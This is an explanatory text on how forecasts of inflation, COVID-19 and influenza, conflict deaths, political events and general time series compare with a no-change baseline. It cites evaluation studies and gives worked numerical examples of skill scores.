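Atkeson and Ohanian tested 264 versions of a Phillips curve model of inflation on US data for 1984–1999. According to Stock and Watson's *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts* (2008), the versions' RMSEs ranged from 0.99 to 1.94 times that of a no-change forecast, so the best version was 1% better. The US Federal Reserve staff's forecasts, which Atkeson and Ohanian could check only up to 1996, had an RMSE 1.01 times that of no change.

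One reason was that the relationship between unemployment and inflation had weakened. Data from 1960 to 1983 implied that 4% unemployment would raise inflation by about one percentage point over the following year, but after 1984 the figure was about a quarter of a point (Clement 2001, *The Magic's Gone*). A model fitted to the earlier years would keep predicting larger changes in inflation than actually occurred.

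The choice of no-change forecast also mattered. Earlier studies had used autoregressions as their baseline, but these were less accurate over 1984–1999 than repeating the past year's inflation. Averaging over a year works well if inflation consists of a slow trend plus temporary noise. Estimating the current trend from the latest quarter alone gives an MSE equal to the variance of the noise. If each quarter's shock to the trend has a tenth of that variance, averaging the last four quarters reduces the MSE to about 0.34 times the noise variance, close to the 0.27 achieved by the best possible weighting.

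Stock and Watson found that Atkeson and Ohanian's exact result depends on the period and on forecasting four quarters ahead. Phillips curves beat the no-change forecast in 1977–1984, and some did so again in parts of the 1990s. But the broader conclusion held when Stock and Watson replaced the no-change forecast with a model that treats inflation as a trend plus noise, with the sizes of both varying over time. Since about 1985, Phillips curves had not on average beaten a good forecast based on inflation alone.

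The years 1990–2003 contain only 14 separate one-year periods. Testing 264 model versions on a span this short provides much less evidence than 264 independent tests would, because the same chance events largely affect all the results. Stock and Watson describe a bootstrap study which found that much of the poor performance could have arisen by chance even if the Phillips curve was stable.

A constant forecast of 2% also beat the no-change forecast for US inflation excluding food and energy prices between 1995 and 2007, when forecasting two years ahead but not one. The test was not fair, because the researchers chose 2% afterwards, but the result fits the familiar switch from persistence to climatology at longer lead times. When a central bank keeps inflation near a target, inflation has an average to return to.

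Faust and Wright (2013), in *Forecasting Inflation*, found that surveys of forecasters beat most model-based forecasts, often by a wide margin. A smooth path from the survey's estimate of current inflation to its long-run forecast did about as well as the surveys. That path is damped persistence with better estimates of current inflation and its average.

### COVID-19 and influenza

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from more than 90 research groups, starting in April 2020. Its baseline is a random walk. The median forecast for every future week is the latest weekly count, and the spread comes from past weekly changes. Suppose there were 500 deaths last week and past changes were +80, −20 and +30. The baseline also includes the opposite changes, −80, +20 and −30, so that rises and falls are equally likely. Its possible values for next week are 420, 470, 480, 520, 530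 and 580. To forecast two weeks ahead, it adds two randomly chosen changes to the latest count, and so on for later weeks.

The Hub scored forecasts with the weighted interval score, which penalizes wide prediction intervals and, more heavily, outcomes that fall outside them. A model can therefore beat the baseline without a better central forecast. The baseline's intervals combine changes from calm and volatile periods, so they tend to be too wide in quiet weeks and too narrow in a surge.

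In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) evaluated 27 models that had consistently forecast deaths up to October 2021. Two thirds were more accurate than the baseline. The Hub's ensemble, which combined the models, was the most consistently accurate.

Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because they follow infections by several weeks, so recent case counts show where deaths are heading. Cases have no such reliable early signal. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) found that an ensemble's performance held steady up to four weeks ahead for deaths but declined at longer horizons for cases.

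Turning points are the main difficulty. Suppose weekly cases run 1,000, 1,200 and 1,440, then drop to 1,300. For the third week, a no-change forecast is 240 too low, while extending the 20% growth is exactly right. For the fourth week, the no-change forecast is 140 too high, and extending the growth gives a forecast 428 too high. A model that follows the trend is more accurate than no change while cases rise steadily, but its error at the peak can be large enough to cancel that advantage.

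*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams. Most models beat the baseline overall, but they did worst when cases were changing quickly. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 95% prediction intervals. A good average score was therefore of little use to hospitals, which most needed the forecasts in those weeks.

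Influenza forecasts had a more mixed record. Mathis and colleagues (2024) evaluated US FluSight forecasts of weekly hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead. In the 2021–22 season, 6 of 23 models beat the no-change baseline, compared with 12 of 18 in 2022–23. The FluSight ensemble came second in the first season and fifth in the next. The teams, the data and the epidemic all changed between the seasons, so the improvement does not show that the models got better.

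### Armed conflict

VIEWS, a research project that forecasts political violence, held a competition to predict changes in the number of deaths in African conflicts between October 2020 and March 2021. Participants forecast the change in the logarithm of monthly deaths for countries and for small squares on a map. One benchmark always predicted no change.

Most places have no conflict deaths in most months, so a forecast of zero is very hard to beat. Suppose each place has a 1% chance of 100 deaths next month and otherwise has none, so that the expected number is one. A forecast of zero has a mean absolute error of 1, while a forecast of one death has a mean absolute error of 1.98. The forecast of one death does better on mean squared error, but only slightly, with 99 compared with 100 for the forecast of zero.

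Knowing which places are at risk barely changes this. If half the places have a 2% risk and the rest have none, a forecaster who knows which are which can lower the squared error by only 2%, a skill score of 0.02. That knowledge could still be very valuable to an aid agency.

The competition also used a new score, which added a penalty for predicting an increase when deaths fell, or the reverse. The no-change forecast beat every submitted model on this score, but that result reflects the score's design more than the quality of the models. Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023) explained in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* that the penalty encourages forecasters to report changes closer to zero than they expect, and that a forecast of exactly zero never has the wrong direction.

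The models were still useful. Vesco, Hegre and colleagues (2022), in *United They Stand*, found that an ensemble of the entries predicted better than the average entry. For its next competition, in 2023–24, VIEWS asked for full probability distributions of the number of deaths, so a model could get credit for assigning a small probability to a large escalation. The benchmarks also became more demanding. One was centred on the last observed count, and another drew its possible outcomes from the previous twelve months.

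### Political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested human judgement against similarly simple rules. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. The experts typically assigned probabilities to three possible futures, such as a country's growth staying about the same, rising or falling.

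Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with rules that extended each country's recent record and with autoregressive models that also used other variables. The experts did only slightly better than a forecast that gave the three possible outcomes equal probability. They did not clearly outperform the simple extrapolations in any area, and the autoregressive models did better than both. Many experts gave too much probability to dramatic changes.

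Tetlock's result is compatible with the success of surveys in forecasting inflation. A survey combines many people's forecasts, which cancels some of their individual errors, and its respondents follow one much-studied number. Tetlock scored individuals, often on events several years away. His comparison is a reason to doubt a lone expert's bold prediction, but it does not show that human judgement adds nothing to a recent trend.

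### General-purpose time-series models

Some machine-learning models are now trained on a large collection of time series and then used to forecast series that were not in the training data. Researchers usually score them against the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one cycle earlier, because many of the series have strong daily, weekly or yearly cycles.

As recently as 2018, only one of the six pure machine-learning entries in the M4 competition, which used 100,000 time series, beat a no-change forecast adjusted for the season.

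*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks from areas such as energy, retail and health. A model's score is 1 minus the geometric mean, across tasks, of its error divided by the error of the seasonal naive forecast. The geometric mean suits ratios because a model that halves the baseline's error on one task and doubles it on another scores zero. With an ordinary average, the same model would score −0.25.

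Chronos-2, a model from the same group at Amazon, had a skill score of about 47% for probability forecasts in the results published with it in October 2025. A combination of classical statistical methods scored about 20%, and repeating the last value scored below zero. These models do more than copy the latest observation. But these scores are averages over many series with regular cycles and known influences, such as holidays and planned promotions, so they do not imply similar skill in forecasting a currency.

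### What made no change strong or weak

No change is a strong baseline when changes are unpredictable, and also when the score gives little credit for predicting them.

| Target | Why no change was strong | What helped forecasters beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | Traders act on predictable changes | Many predictors, mostly in financial stress |
| Inflation | Its link with unemployment weakened | Surveys, and a stable long-run average |
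| COVID-19 deaths | Weekly counts often changed slowly | Earlier case counts, and ensembles |
| COVID-19 cases | Turning points came with little warning | Steady growth or decline |
| Conflict deaths | Most places stayed at zero | Scores that reward small probabilities |
| Political events | Experts expected too much change | Recent trends and statistical models |
| Mixed time series | Weak except where the series resembles a random walk | Cycles and patterns shared with other series |

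A skill score that is good in one row may therefore be poor in another. A 2% reduction in squared error is notable for monthly exchange rates, where traders quickly remove any larger pattern by exploiting it. The same reduction would be poor for hourly electricity demand, where the time of day alone predicts much of the change. For conflict, it could mean that the model has identified every place at risk.
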